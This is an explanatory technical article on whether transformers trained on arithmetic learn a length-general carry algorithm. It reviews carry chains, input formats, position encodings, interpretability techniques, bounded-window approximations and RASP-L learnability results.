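# Do transformers that add longer numbers than they were trained on carry correctly? The mechanistic evidence

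## Addition, carries and how a transformer is asked to add

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. Researchers also train small transformers from scratch on arithmetic alone, because they can generate unlimited examples with exact answers and compare the network's behaviour with a known method. A few of these models add numbers far longer than any in their training data. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained models on sums of up to 40 digits, and their best run got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right.

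That model learned to add through training, which adjusted about 25 million weights until its outputs matched the examples. Researchers therefore have to infer its method from its mistakes or its internal states. It may have learned a carry rule that holds at every length, or an approximation that works out each carry from only the few digit pairs just below. The approximation would get nearly every random sum right but would fail on sums designed so that those few pairs produce the wrong carry.

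### The carry rule

Schoolbook addition starts at the units and moves left. At each position, it adds two digits $a$ and $b$ and an incoming carry $c$, which is 0 at the units and 0 or 1 elsewhere. The answer digit is $(a+b+c) \bmod 10$, and the outgoing carry is $\lfloor (a+b+c)/10 \rfloor$, which is 1 when the total is at least 10 and 0 otherwise. The same rule, with 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases, applies at every position, so the procedure works for numbers of any length.

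For most digit pairs, the outgoing carry doesn't depend on the incoming one. A pair that sums to 10 or more always generates a carry, and a pair that sums to 8 or less stops any incoming carry. Only a pair that sums to 9 passes the incoming carry on. *Cascade-free sequences, dispersion index, and state avoidance for stateful digit-wise operations* (Moj, 2026) gives the size of each class in any base. In base 10, 45 of the 100 possible pairs generate a carry, 10 pass it on and 45 stop it.

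A carry chain is a run of neighbouring positions through which one carry passes, and its length is the number of those positions. The sum 2457 + 1346 = 3803 contains one:

| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit pair | 2, 1 | 4, 3 | 5, 4 | 7, 6 |
| Pair sum | 3 | 7 | 9 | 13 |
| Class | stops | stops | passes on | generates |
| Incoming carry | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer digit | 3 | 8 | 0 | 3 |

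In 2457 + 1346 = 3803, the units generate a carry, the tens pass it on, and the hundreds absorb it, so the chain has length 2. If the 7 becomes a 1, the sum is 2451 + 1346 = 3797. The hundreds digit of the answer changes from 8 to 7, although the digits being added in the tens and hundreds columns are the same.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) gives 381 + 619 = 1000 as an example of the longest carry chain possible with three-digit numbers. It counts three positions in the chain, including the one that generates the carry. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) instead measures the longest run of columns whose digits sum to 9. By that measure, the same chain has length two, and runs that no carry enters also count.

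Long carry chains are rare in random sums. When digits are drawn uniformly, each additional position makes a chain ten times less likely. A chain of six or more positions starts at a given column with probability 0.45 × 0.1⁵, so about one in 2,300 additions of 100-digit numbers contains one.

### How a transformer processes a sum

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens. In most of the small addition models each character is one token, so 42+39= is six tokens. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, its internal state, and then updates all these states through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the two kinds of component in a layer. Attention heads move information between positions: each head computes, for every token, a set of weights over the tokens, and brings in a weighted mix of what it finds there.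 Feed-forward layers, or MLPs, work on one position at a time and apply the same transformation at each. Both add their output to the running state $h$, so that for layer $\ell$ (leaving out a normalisation step)

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

For addition, attention has to fetch the digits, and feed-forward layers are the natural place to combine them.

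A transformer has a fixed number of layers. Both groups of Zhou and colleagues used six for their addition models, with eight heads in each layer, whether the sum had 5 digits or 100. One pass through six layers cannot perform a hundred carry steps in sequence. But the model runs a new pass for each token of its answer, taking each new token as input before it computes the next. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues describe this as an outer loop around the fixed stack. Later passes can use anything the model has already written, but information only flows forwards, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

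Attention also needs a way to tell 42 from 24, which most designs supply with a position encoding. An absolute encoding gives each position its own vector and adds it to the state of the token there. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, point out that the learned version has no vector for positions outside its fixed range. Even inside the range, a vector that was never trained is useless, so Zhou, Bradley and colleagues packed many sums into each training sequence and shifted them to give every position vector some training.

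A relative encoding depends on the distance between two tokens. Usually it adds a bias to the attention score, and schemes differ in how they compute the bias from the distance. Zhou, Alon and colleagues used a scheme called FIRE in their best model. FIRE scales the distance by the position of the token that is attending, which keeps the value between 0 and 1 however long the input is, and a small learned network turns that value into the bias. They combined FIRE with randomized positions. During training, position numbers are drawn in increasing order from a range wider than the test needs, so the model has already seen large position numbers when it is tested on long sums. Rotary encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle proportional to position, so position affects the comparison only through distance. But Kazemnejad and colleagues found that in practice it extrapolated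 more like an absolute scheme.

Some models have no position encoding, but they can still infer position because a token that attends only backwards has a different number of tokens behind it at each position. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the start token a weight of 1/2 at the second position and 1/50 at the fiftieth, and later layers can use this difference. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that the first layer can recover absolute position, and in their tests on ten tasks, models without an encoding ranked best overall. Zhou, Alon and colleagues got the opposite result for addition with FIRE, so the ranking seems to depend on the task and on how the sum is written.

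### Ways of writing the sum

The same addition can reach the model in several forms. Here is 42 + 39 = 81 in the ones that matter most:

| Format | Text |
|---|---|
| Forward | 42+39=81 |
| Reversed answer | 42+39=18 |
| Reversed operands and answer | 24+93=18 |
| Forward, with index hints | a4b2+a3b9=a8b1 |
| Reversed answer, with index hints | a4b2+a3b9=b1a8 |

Forward format puts the most significant digit of the answer first, as people write it, while reversed format starts with the least significant digit. Papers use "reversed" both for models that flip only the answer and for models that flip the operands too.

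The order of the answer's digits determines how much the model must work out before it writes the first one. For example, 4999 + 5000 = 9999 but 4999 + 5001 = 10000, so changing the last digit of one operand can change the first digit of the answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, state in a lemma that an algorithm that outputs the most significant digit first needs all the operand digits from the start. A companion lemma states that in reversed order, each step needs only two operand digits and the carry from the previous step. In their experiments on numbers of up to three digits, a model of about 10.6 million parameters levelled off a little above 85% accuracy in forward format, even with 10,000 training examples. With reversed answers, it added almost perfectly with about 2,500 examples.

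The written answer doesn't include the carries, so a model working in reversed format has to infer them. It can do this from the digits one place lower, including the answer digit it has just produced. As *The Confidence Shortcut* explains, if the operand digits there sum to 9, an answer digit of 0 means that a carry came through, and a 9 means that none did. For any other sum, the operand digits alone determine the carry. Because the answer digit already reflects any carry from the lower columns, the model can use one short lookup instead of tracing back through them. The model can't use this shortcut for the first answer digit in forward format.

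Index hints are marker tokens placed beside the digits. Digits with the same place value get the same marker in both operands and in the answer. In the table, b marks the units. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues introduced index hints in this form and padded the operands with zeros to equal length, so 88 + 842 becomes 0088 + 0842, with four markers on each number. The extra leading zero makes room for a final carry.

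### Finding the digits and getting the carry right

Zhou, Alon and colleagues split addition into two sub-tasks: finding the operand digits that belong to the current place, and summing them with the incoming carry. The hints address the first sub-task, which does not involve carrying.

Finding the operand digits that match each answer digit is hard because their distance from it depends on the length of the sum. Suppose both operands and the answer have $n$ digits and run in the same order. Each answer digit then stands $n+1$ tokens after its partner in the second operand and $2n+2$ tokens after its partner in the first. Training on up to 40 digits covers distances of up to 41 and 82, while a 100-digit sum requires 101 and 202. With hints, the model can ignore distance. It can find the earlier copy of the current hint and read the digit that follows, a match-and-copy operation that transformers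 learn readily. Interpretability researchers call the attention heads that do this induction heads. The hints must also have appeared in training. Zhou, Alon and colleagues drew each training sum's hints as a consecutive stretch from an ordered set of 102 symbols, so all of them appeared in training even when the sums were short.

The same paper describes finding the digits as the main obstacle to longer sums, because the summing step has only a finite set of possible inputs. That seems right for reversed format, where those inputs are the 200 cases of the schoolbook rule. It's less convincing for forward format, where the incoming carry can depend on every lower digit, so the problem of working it out grows with the length of the operands.

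A wrong answer to a long sum can come from either sub-task. *Rational Transductors* (2026) reports a standard transformer that fitted 20-digit sums but scored 0% at 100 digits, and attributes the failure to carries that had to travel too far. But that model used learned absolute encodings, and the vectors for the later positions were presumably untrained, so it could have failed just as completely on sums with no carries. Models with index hints give cleaner evidence about carrying, but the hints supply the alignment that a person adding two numbers has to work out.

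### Scoring

Length generalization means answering correctly on inputs longer than any seen in training. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured it in the usual way, by training on examples up to a threshold length $L$ and testing on longer ones. They mostly used $L = 20$ and tested up to 40.

The usual score is exact match, the share of sums in which every answer digit is right. On long answers, even a small error rate per digit lowers this score substantially. If digit errors are independent, a model that gets each digit right 99.9% of the time will get only about 90% of 101-digit answers entirely right, and a score of 98% corresponds to about 99.98% accuracy per digit.

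Exact match is also a weak test of carrying when few of the test sums contain long carry chains. Zhou, Alon and colleagues tested on 1,000 random sums at each length. At 100 digits, such a sample should contain fewer than one sum with a chain of six or more positions. A model that worked out each carry from only the five digit pairs below it would therefore lose almost no accuracy on this test.

### Looking inside the model

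Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how a model adds, so researchers examine its components. They use the term "circuit" for the set of attention heads and feed-forward layers that carries out a given computation, and they mostly use three techniques to find one.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. The experimenter then checks which answers become wrong. If sums with carries fail but sums without carries stay correct, the component was necessary for handling carries on those inputs. A null result is weaker evidence because backup heads sometimes compensate for an ablated head and hide its role, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

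Activation patching copies an internal state from one run into another. An experimenter might save the state at one layer and position while the model processes 2457 + 1346, then insert it while the model processes 2451 + 1346. If the hundreds digit of the answer changes from 7 to 8, that state was sufficient to produce the carry, at least for this pair of sums. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) applies the method to a transformer that multiplies, and counts how often a digit changes to the value implied by the other run's carry. Patching and ablation can give different results without either being wrong. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in an idealized model, patching any one of several components can be enough to flip a decision, even though removing any one of them changes nothing.

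A linear probe is a linear classifier that the experimenter trains to read some quantity, such as the incoming carry at the hundreds, from the model's internal state. High accuracy shows that the information is available at that point, but not that the model uses it, a distinction that *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats as well established. High accuracy on carries is also easy to overinterpret because a probe that picked up only the digit pair directly below would still score around 95% on random sums. That pair settles the incoming carry in 90 cases out of 100, and guessing "no carry" is right in about half of the remaining ten.

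## Procedures that could produce correct sums, and the errors each would make

At least four procedures could produce a high score on random sums. A model could pass the carry along one position at a time, find the digit pair that decides it, or recover it from the answer digit just written. In principle, these three give the right carry at any length. The fourth, a bounded-window approximation, works out each carry from a fixed number of lower pairs and fails when the carry depends on a pair further down. The procedures go wrong on different sums, so a well-chosen test can often rule some out before anyone examines the weights.

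### Passing the carry along

The serial carry is the schoolbook method of adding one column at a time, from the units up. Each step passes only one bit, the carry, to the next, but the steps have to happen in order, so an $n$-digit sum takes $n$ steps. A transformer with a fixed number of layers would have to spread them over many forward passes, one for each answer digit. A looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly, could run more loops on longer sums.

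Grouping the digit pairs makes the same calculation faster. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, label each pair 1 if it generates a carry, 0 if it stops one, and U (for uncertain) if it sums to 9. Their function TriAdd takes the labels of a higher and a lower pair and returns the higher pair's label, unless that label is U, in which case it returns the lower pair's. Combining all the labels down to the units gives the exact carry. The result is the same however the labels are grouped, so a network can combine neighbouring pairs first, then blocks of two, then blocks of four.

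*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) proves that $\lceil \log_2 T \rceil$ layers are enough to run any finite-state rule for $T$ steps, and carrying is such a rule, with two states. Six layers are therefore enough for 64 positions, and seven for 100. A six-layer model that added this way could handle every carry chain of up to 64 positions correctly, well past a 40-digit training limit, and still fail on longer ones. The proof constructs a separate network for each $T$, with a bound on the weights that grows slightly faster than $T$, so it doesn't show that one set of weights can work at every length.

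### Finding the pair that decides the carry

In forward format, the model needs the carry into the top position before it has written anything. It can get the carry into any position $i$ without stepping through the positions, by finding the nearest lower pair that does not sum to 9. If that pair sums to 10 or more, the carry is 1. If it sums to 8 or less, or if no such pair exists, the carry is 0. The rule is exact because every pair in between sums to 9 and passes on whatever carry it receives.

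In 555 + 446, padded to 0555 + 0446, the digit pairs sum to 0, 9, 9 and 11 from thousands to units. For the thousands, hundreds and tens, the nearest lower pair that doesn't sum to 9 is the units pair, which generates a carry. All three positions therefore receive a carry, and the answer is 1001.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues wrote a version of this lookahead as a program in RASP-L, a small language for computations that transformers should learn easily. Reading from the top, the program keeps a running count of the pairs that don't sum to 9, which gives 1, 1, 1, 2 for this example. A generating pair with count $z$ sends its carry to the first position with count $z-1$. The units pair has count 2, so its carry goes to the thousands. For the rest of the chain, the program uses the digit it just wrote. If that digit includes a carry and the next pair down sums to 9, that pair must have received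 a carry too. The program therefore searches the operands only at the top of each chain.

The number of layers this takes does not grow with the length of the sum, provided that attention can pick out the deciding pair. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) studies the same retrieval problem in a simpler form. Its sequences contain instructions to write a bit, ignore a bit, or read back the last bit written. When numbers are added, a generating pair acts as an instruction to write a 1, a stopping pair as an instruction to write a 0, and a pair that sums to 9 as an instruction to ignore. The paper proves that a transformer with two layers and one head can do the task. The transformer's second layer scores each position for holding a write instruction, adds a smaller bonus for being recent, and takes the bit from the position with the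 highest score.

That construction needs sharp attention, and ordinary attention uses softmax, which gives every token a weight proportional to the exponential of its score. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that when the scores stay within a fixed spread $\delta$, no token among $n$ can receive a weight above

$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta}.$$

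The weight on any single token therefore falls towards zero as the input grows. They also showed that the scores do stay bounded in a transformer whose inputs come from a finite set of vectors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that one token out of $N$ can hold half the attention only if its score exceeds the others by about $\ln N$.

Measured spreads suggest that this matters at the lengths in question. Veličković and colleagues ran about 4,000 tokens of code through Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, and found an average spread of 5.69 across its heads. With that spread, a head could put at most 88% of its attention on one token of a 20-digit sum in plain forward format, 60% at 100 digits, and 13% at 1,000 digits. Some heads had a spread as high as 14.78, so these percentages are illustrations rather than limits for an addition model. A carry is also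 a yes-or-no quantity, so a feed-forward layer could round a 60% signal to the right answer.

Length causes a different problem when the score also depends on distance. Suppose a head gives each pair that doesn't sum to 9 a bonus of $A$ and subtracts $B$ for every place of distance. A deciding pair $d$ places down scores $A - Bd$, while the pair immediately below scores $-B$ if it sums to 9. The deciding pair scores higher only while $d - 1 < A/B$, so with fixed weights, even a head that correctly favors nearby pairs and pairs that don't sum to 9 will fail on a long enough chain. Liu and colleagues saw something like this in a one-layer model trained on 500-token sequences. When they tested it on an 834-token sequence with only two writes, the later positions put nearly all their attention on recent tokens that carried no information.

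Dilution has some partial solutions. Liu and colleagues point out that it does no harm if the ignored tokens add nothing to the head's output, because a later normalisation step can scale up what remains. But in a random sum, nine in ten digit pairs generate or stop a carry, so most of the competing pairs do add something. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that α-entmax, a replacement for softmax, can keep the same attention pattern however long the input gets. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues avoid the problem in their theory by allowing infinite weights, which a trained network can't have.

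### Reading the carry from the last answer digit

In reversed format the search is unnecessary, because the last answer digit already reflects any carry from below. Let $s$ be the sum of the previous digit pair, $o$ the answer digit the model wrote there, and $c'$ the carry it now needs. In symbols, the short lookup described earlier is

$$c' = 1 \iff s \ge 10 \ \text{ or } \ (s = 9 \text{ and } o = 0).$$

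The next answer digit then depends on only five digits: the two operand digits at the new position, the two at the previous position, and the answer digit just written. If that answer digit is right, the next one will be too. The units position has no incoming carry, so by induction the whole answer is right, however long it is. The lookup is the same at every position, so it gets no harder along a chain of 100 positions.

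Random training sums also contain many examples of the lookup. The lookup needs the written digit to detect a carry only when a pair sums to 9 and itself receives a carry, which happens at about 5% of positions in random sums, or about twice in a random 40-digit sum. Training data can therefore include every case many thousands of times without including a long chain. A forward model that has to search for the deciding pair, however, may have to search over distances that never occurred in training.

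The same rule can be shortened to $c' = 1$ exactly when $o < s$. The two forms agree whenever the previous answer digit is correct, but they can differ when it is wrong. Suppose the previous pair sums to 5 and the model has mistakenly written 3. The longer form gives no carry because 5 is below 9, while the shorter form gives a carry because 3 is less than 5. An experimenter could create such cases by overwriting answer digits, and use them to tell which form a model has learned. With the longer form, an error in one digit can spread only if the pair at that position sums to 9, so most errors would stay isolated.

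### Using a fixed window of lower pairs

The bounded-window approximation is the lookahead rule with a cut-off. It examines the $w$ pairs below a position and takes the carry from the nearest one that doesn't sum to 9. If all $w$ sum to 9, it falls back on a default, here "no carry". With a window of one, each position uses only the pair immediately below it:

| 0555 + 0446 | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
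|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair sum | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Carry by full lookahead | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer digit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Carry by window of one | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer digit | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 |

With a window of one, the carry reaches the tens but not the hundreds, so the procedure gives 0901. Quirke and colleagues report the same answer from an earlier one-layer model. A window of $w$ handles chains of up to $w$ positions and loses the carry on longer ones.

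How often this happens in random sums follows from the digit-pair classes. Let $c$ be the probability that a carry leaves a given position. A pair generates one with probability 0.45 and passes one on with probability 0.1, so far from the units

$$c = 0.45 + 0.1c, \qquad c = 0.5.$$

*Carries, Shuffling and An Amazing Matrix* (Diaconis and Fulman, 2008) gives the exact probability of a carry after $j$ columns, when adding two base-10 numbers with random digits, as $\tfrac12(1-10^{-j})$. This is 0.45 after the units and 0.495 after the tens, so the limit of 0.5 is a good approximation by the second column.

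The window fails at a position when all $w$ pairs in it sum to 9 and a carry enters the lowest of them. These events are independent, because the carry depends only on digits further down. The error rate per position is therefore about

$$0.5 \times 0.1^{w}.$$

A window of three gives 0.0005. In a 100-digit sum that makes about 0.05 wrong digits on average, hence an exact match of roughly 95%. The precise figure is nearer 96%, since one lost carry sometimes spoils several neighbouring digits. Other windows give:

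| Window | Errors per position | Exact match on random 100-digit sums |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 0.005 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 96% |
| 4 | 0.00005 | 99.6% |
| 5 | 0.000005 | 99.96% |

With the "no carry" default, all of these windows score zero on 100-digit hard-carry sums, whose carry chains are as long as the operands allow.

Chip designers deliberately build windows like this into approximate adders, which shorten the carry chain and lose some accuracy as a result. *Design and Analysis of High Performance Heterogeneous Block-based Approximate Adders* (2021) derives the error rate as the same kind of product, multiplying the probability that the lower segment generates a carry by the probability that the next segment passes it on.

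*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that large language models use a window of one and guess at random when the next pair sums to 9. For 147 + 255, a model following this rule would guess between 3 and 4 for the first digit. The paper predicts 97.4% accuracy on the first digit of three-digit sums, close to what it reports for two models. But that prediction treats all 19 possible pair sums as equally likely. With uniform digits, a pair sums to 9 one time in ten, so the rule should give 95% accuracy. The two models scored between 94.6% and 98.0%, with three of the four results above 97%, so they seem to do somewhat better than a strict window of one.

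A window could also be as wide as the training sums. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, argue that a model with relative positions, trained without limit on $n$-digit sums, fails on longer ones only where $n-1$ consecutive lower pairs all sum to 9. They put the probability of this below $1/10^{n-1}$, but that bound applies to a single position, so the chance of at least one failure rises with the length of the sum. Their argument also leaves out the answer digits already written. This suits forward format, but in reversed format, which they used in their experiments, a model can use those digits and do without the window.

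### What the mistakes would look like

A wrong carry changes an answer digit by exactly one, if 9 and 0 count as neighbours. A digit that is wrong for an unrelated reason could be off by any amount, and if it were picked at random from the nine wrong digits, it would be off by one only two times in nine. So the size of the digit errors is some evidence of whether wrong carries caused them.

A procedure that computes each carry from a bounded window of digits stays accurate up to some carry-chain length and then fails, however many digits the rest of the sum has. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, found this pattern in an older network that applies the same convolutions repeatedly. Their models got more than 99% of random sums right, even when the sums were much longer than those in training. But among 1,121 decimal addition models that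 differed only in their random seed, 94% crossed a 50% error rate at carries of 7 to 9 digits, and the best model did so at 112. Random tests would rarely reveal such a limit, because a model with a seven-digit window would get only about one random 100-digit sum in 240,000 wrong.

A wrong answer also shows where the carry was lost. If the default is "no carry", every wrong answer is too small, as *An Accurate and Efficient Method to Calculate the Error Statistics* (2017) proves for the corresponding hardware adders. In decimal, each lost carry makes the answer too small by a power of ten. The window of one gave 901 for 555 + 446, which is 100 too small. A model that used the window only at the top of the chain, then inferred the remaining carries from its own output, would write 0991, which is 10 too small.

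When every digit pair in the model's window sums to 9, a carry enters the window about half the time, so random training sums barely favor either default, "carry" or "no carry". If the model learned to default to "carry", it would pass every hard-carry test but fail on sums such as 555 + 444 = 999, where no carry enters the run of 9s. Forward models failed the hard-carry tests of Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, but a model that passes them should also be tested on long runs of 9s without a carry.

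If each answer digit independently has the same small probability $p$ of being wrong, exact-match accuracy on an $n$-digit answer is $(1-p)^n$, which declines smoothly with length and has no threshold. Accuracy at one length then predicts accuracy at other lengths. For example, a model that gets 98% of 100-digit answers right should get about 96% right at 200 digits and 82% at 1,000. The accuracy of a serial carry with occasional errors would also decline smoothly with the length of the carry chain, because the carry bit could be lost at each extra position.

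Misaligned digits produce errors even when there is nothing to carry. If attention fetches a digit from the neighbouring column, the model adds the wrong pair, and the result can be off by any amount. The model may also skip or repeat a column, which can give the answer the wrong number of digits. Sums in which every pair adds up to 8 or less isolate this failure, because they have no carries. A model that fails on those sums at 100 digits has trouble finding the right digits, so its score on ordinary sums is weak evidence about its carry rule.

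### A correct rule that runs unreliably

A network can have the right rule and still make mistakes because its attention is spread over too many positions or other signals interfere. Unlike the errors of a wrong rule, these mistakes can't be predicted from any simple property of the carry chain. The same sum still normally produces the same answer when the model always picks its most likely token.

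In their flip-flop experiments, for example, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on sequences in which 80% of the instructions were to ignore, then tested them with 98% and with 10%. The models made scattered errors on both, and the error rate varied between training runs. They were mostly right even when the last write was far away, and they made errors even when it was close. This doesn't fit an explanation Liu and colleagues considered, that the models simply used a window of recent tokens, because accuracy would then be near chance when the last write was far away. A small recurrent network, which updates a stored state one token at a time, was perfect in all 100 runs. Liu and colleagues also saw rare errors in large language models, more frequent on longer inputs.

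Remedies that reduce the errors can help separate the two explanations. Training with an extra penalty for diffuse attention cut the transformers' errors by about a factor of ten, which suggests that diffuse attention caused many of them. Training on the rare sequences worked even better, but it's less informative because it could just as well replace a wrong rule with a right one. A cleaner test would be to sharpen the attention of a model that is already trained. This should help if the deciding pair already has the highest score and the other pairs dilute it. If a different pair has the highest score, sharpening would make the errors worse, a risk that Veličković and colleagues point out for attention in general.

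### What should count as a true carry algorithm

Price and colleagues describe the "true" algorithm as one that generalizes perfectly to all inputs. That standard is too strict for softmax transformers. When attention scores are bounded, attention to any single token shrinks toward zero as the input grows, so even a model with the reversed-format rule would at some length fail to retrieve the five digits it needs. The standard would not distinguish that model from one with a window of three.

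It is more useful to define the rule separately from the range over which the network can execute it. A model has a true carry algorithm in a given format if one fixed computation gives the correct carry for every chain length up to some limit, and if that computation determines the digits the model writes. The limit must come from the model's attention, numerical precision or number of steps, so it should move when those change. If it moves only when the training data contain longer chains, the model probably has an approximation fitted to those data. Price and colleagues also saw this pattern. When they added long carries to 20-digit training sums, the resulting models usually handled carries of length 20 but not 30.

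In reversed format, the definition requires the five-digit lookup at every position. The most direct test is to change the answer digit just written. If the previous pair of operand digits sums to 9 and the experimenter replaces a written 9 with a 0, the next answer digit should go up by one, wrapping from 9 to 0 if necessary. If a model recomputes the carry from a window of operand digits, the change would not affect its next digit. Long carry chains are a useful extra check, but a model with a wide enough window could also pass it.

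In forward format, the model has to find the digit pair that decides the carry at any distance, at least for the top digit of each chain. If an experimenter keeps a run of pairs that sum to 9 fixed and switches the pair below it between generating and stopping a carry, the top digit should change every time, even when the run is longer than any in training. If a looped transformer carries serially, the longest chain it can handle should grow with the number of loops.

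The causal part of the definition applies to any model, but testing the length part requires sums longer than those in training. Even if a model trained and tested only on six-digit sums computes every carry exactly, those tests don't show whether it would carry correctly with a seventh digit.

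## What learnability theory predicts for addition

Short training sums don't determine which method a model learns for adding long ones, because the exact carry rule and a rule that computes each carry from a wide enough window of digits give the same answer on every training sum. Learnability theory is an attempt to predict the outcome from the task and its format, without examining any weights.

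### RASP-L and the ban on position arithmetic

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues derived RASP-L from RASP, a programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. A RASP program turns one sequence into another of the same length. It can apply a function to each token separately, as a feed-forward layer does. For each position, it can also select the positions whose contents meet some condition and average the values there, as an attention head does. A program cannot contain loops or branches, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and each line of the program compiles into at most one layer. The program writes its answer one token at a time, as a transformer does.

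RASP can express some computations that a transformer could represent but would be unlikely to learn. RASP-L is meant to exclude these. Its programs can use only the current and earlier positions, and their values are 8-bit integers, so any operation on a single token is a small lookup table. The strictest limits apply to position numbers. A program can check which of two positions comes first and step to the next or previous one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as adding or halving them.

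This ban exists because the same weights have to work at every length. To add two numbers without index hints, a program might halve the length of the prompt to find where the second operand starts. Some position vectors could support halving on 20-token inputs and others on 50-token inputs, but no natural set works for both. Training on the short inputs therefore gives little reason to expect correct halving on the long ones. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues present this as a prominent feature of the usual training set-up, not as a fundamental limit of transformers. They also list an ordinary Python addition routine and mark what RASP-L forbids in it: halving a length, running backwards through the digits, looping, and using a computed number as an address. Index hints remove the need for addresses by letting the program match symbols instead.

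### The conjecture and its three conditions

The RASP-generalization conjecture concerns transformers that have reached near-optimal accuracy on their training distribution. It holds that such a model is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions:

- Realizability: a single transformer, with one set of weights, can compute the correct next token at every input length.
- Simplicity: RASP-L can express that computation.
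- Diversity: no shorter RASP-L program fits the training data but fails on other inputs.

Simplicity implies realizability, because a RASP-L program works at all lengths. The intuition behind the conjecture is a toy model in which training finds the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. In one experiment, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained a transformer to decide whether 20 bits were all 1s, using only examples in which the last five bits were 1. The transformer then correctly classified every test input whose only 0 was among those five bits. Searching the whole input for a 0 takes one line of RASP-L, while ignoring the last five bits would take more. Training can therefore produce a rule that covers cases missing from the data, and a transformer would need such a rule to handle carry chains of any length.

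The authors call the conjecture "phenomenological" rather than mechanistic. They use the existence of a short program to predict how a model will behave, but explicitly don't claim that the model's weights come to resemble the compiled program. A successful prediction is therefore only indirect evidence about how the model carries.

### Two programs for hinted addition

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues wrote RASP-L programs for addition with index hints in both formats. Both programs start the same way. For each digit of the second operand, the program uses the hint to find the matching digit in the first operand, adds the two and stores the pair sum at the second operand's digit. The model writes each answer digit's hint just before the digit itself and uses that hint to retrieve the stored pair sum. It then needs only the incoming carry to compute the digit.

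In reversed format, the program uses the previous hint to retrieve the sum of the two input digits at the position it has just written. It then applies the lookup described earlier, which takes three statements.

The forward program is harder to write because attention can't reach later tokens. In the operands, the thousands digit comes before the units digit, so the state at the thousands digit can't include information about the units. The program therefore uses the state at the lower digit, which comes after all the higher ones, to record where a carry will stop. In 0555 + 0446, for example, it uses the running count described earlier to find that the carry from the units will stop at the thousands, and it stores that position at the units digit of the second operand. Before writing an answer digit, it checks whether any stored position matches that digit's place. Together with the rule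 for continuing down a chain, this takes ten statements.

Statement counts are only a rough guide to difficulty, since one transformer layer can sometimes implement several lines of a program. The running count, which the carry step in the reversed program does not use, is a more specific difficulty. It can grow without limit as the operands get longer, and Zhou, Bradley and colleagues note that the transformer version of this counting operation needs weights that grow linearly with sequence length.

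If a forward model worked like the forward program, its state at the units digit of the second operand would contain the place where the carry stops, and a linear probe could test for it there.

### What the addition experiments found

The models had learned absolute position encodings. Training sums ranged from one digit to a maximum that varied between experiments, and each setting had 20 runs with different random seeds. Without hints, accuracy was no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training. That failure says little about carrying, since the models may not have found the right digits. With hints, the results on 50-digit sums were:

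| Training sums | Test sums | Forward answer | Reversed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | Strong generalization | Strong generalization |
| Random | Hard-carry | No generalization | Most runs perfect once training went beyond 40 digits |
| Balanced chain lengths | Hard-carry | Strong generalization | Strong generalization |

Testing on random sums rules out only the narrowest windows. At the error rates given earlier, a model with a window of one would get about 9% of random 50-digit sums right, and a model with a window of two would get about 80%. With a window of three, it would get 98%, which would look like strong generalization.

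The hard-carry test used carry chains of 50 positions, far longer than those in the training data. The models trained on 30,000 batches of 64 sequences, each with room for a few sums, or roughly a hundred million digit pairs in total. At the rate for random digits, the longest chain in training was probably eight or nine positions. A window fitted to that data would produce the forward models' failure, but the paper reports only exact match, so it isn't clear whether lost carries caused the wrong answers. The paper also reports hard-carry results only for 50-digit sums. Forward models might have failed on 30-digit hard-carry sums too, even though they had trained on random sums of that length.

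The reversed models' success is consistent with a lookup from the last answer digit, since random sums contain every case of that rule. A model that used a window of operand digits would need a default for runs of 9s longer than any it had seen. Random data hardly favor either default, so many models would probably learn the wrong one and fail the test completely, but most were perfect. It is less clear why the models needed training sums of about 40 digits, since much shorter sums contain the same cases. The threshold probably has more to do with finding the digits in a long input than with carrying.

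Zhou, Bradley and colleagues made the balanced training set by drawing the length of each carry chain uniformly, between zero and the length of the first number, and then building a sum with a chain of that length. Long chains were therefore common, and forward models trained on this set passed the hard-carry test. Since the architecture could solve sums with 50-position chains, the result suggests that the earlier failure came from the training data, not from a limit on attention or depth.

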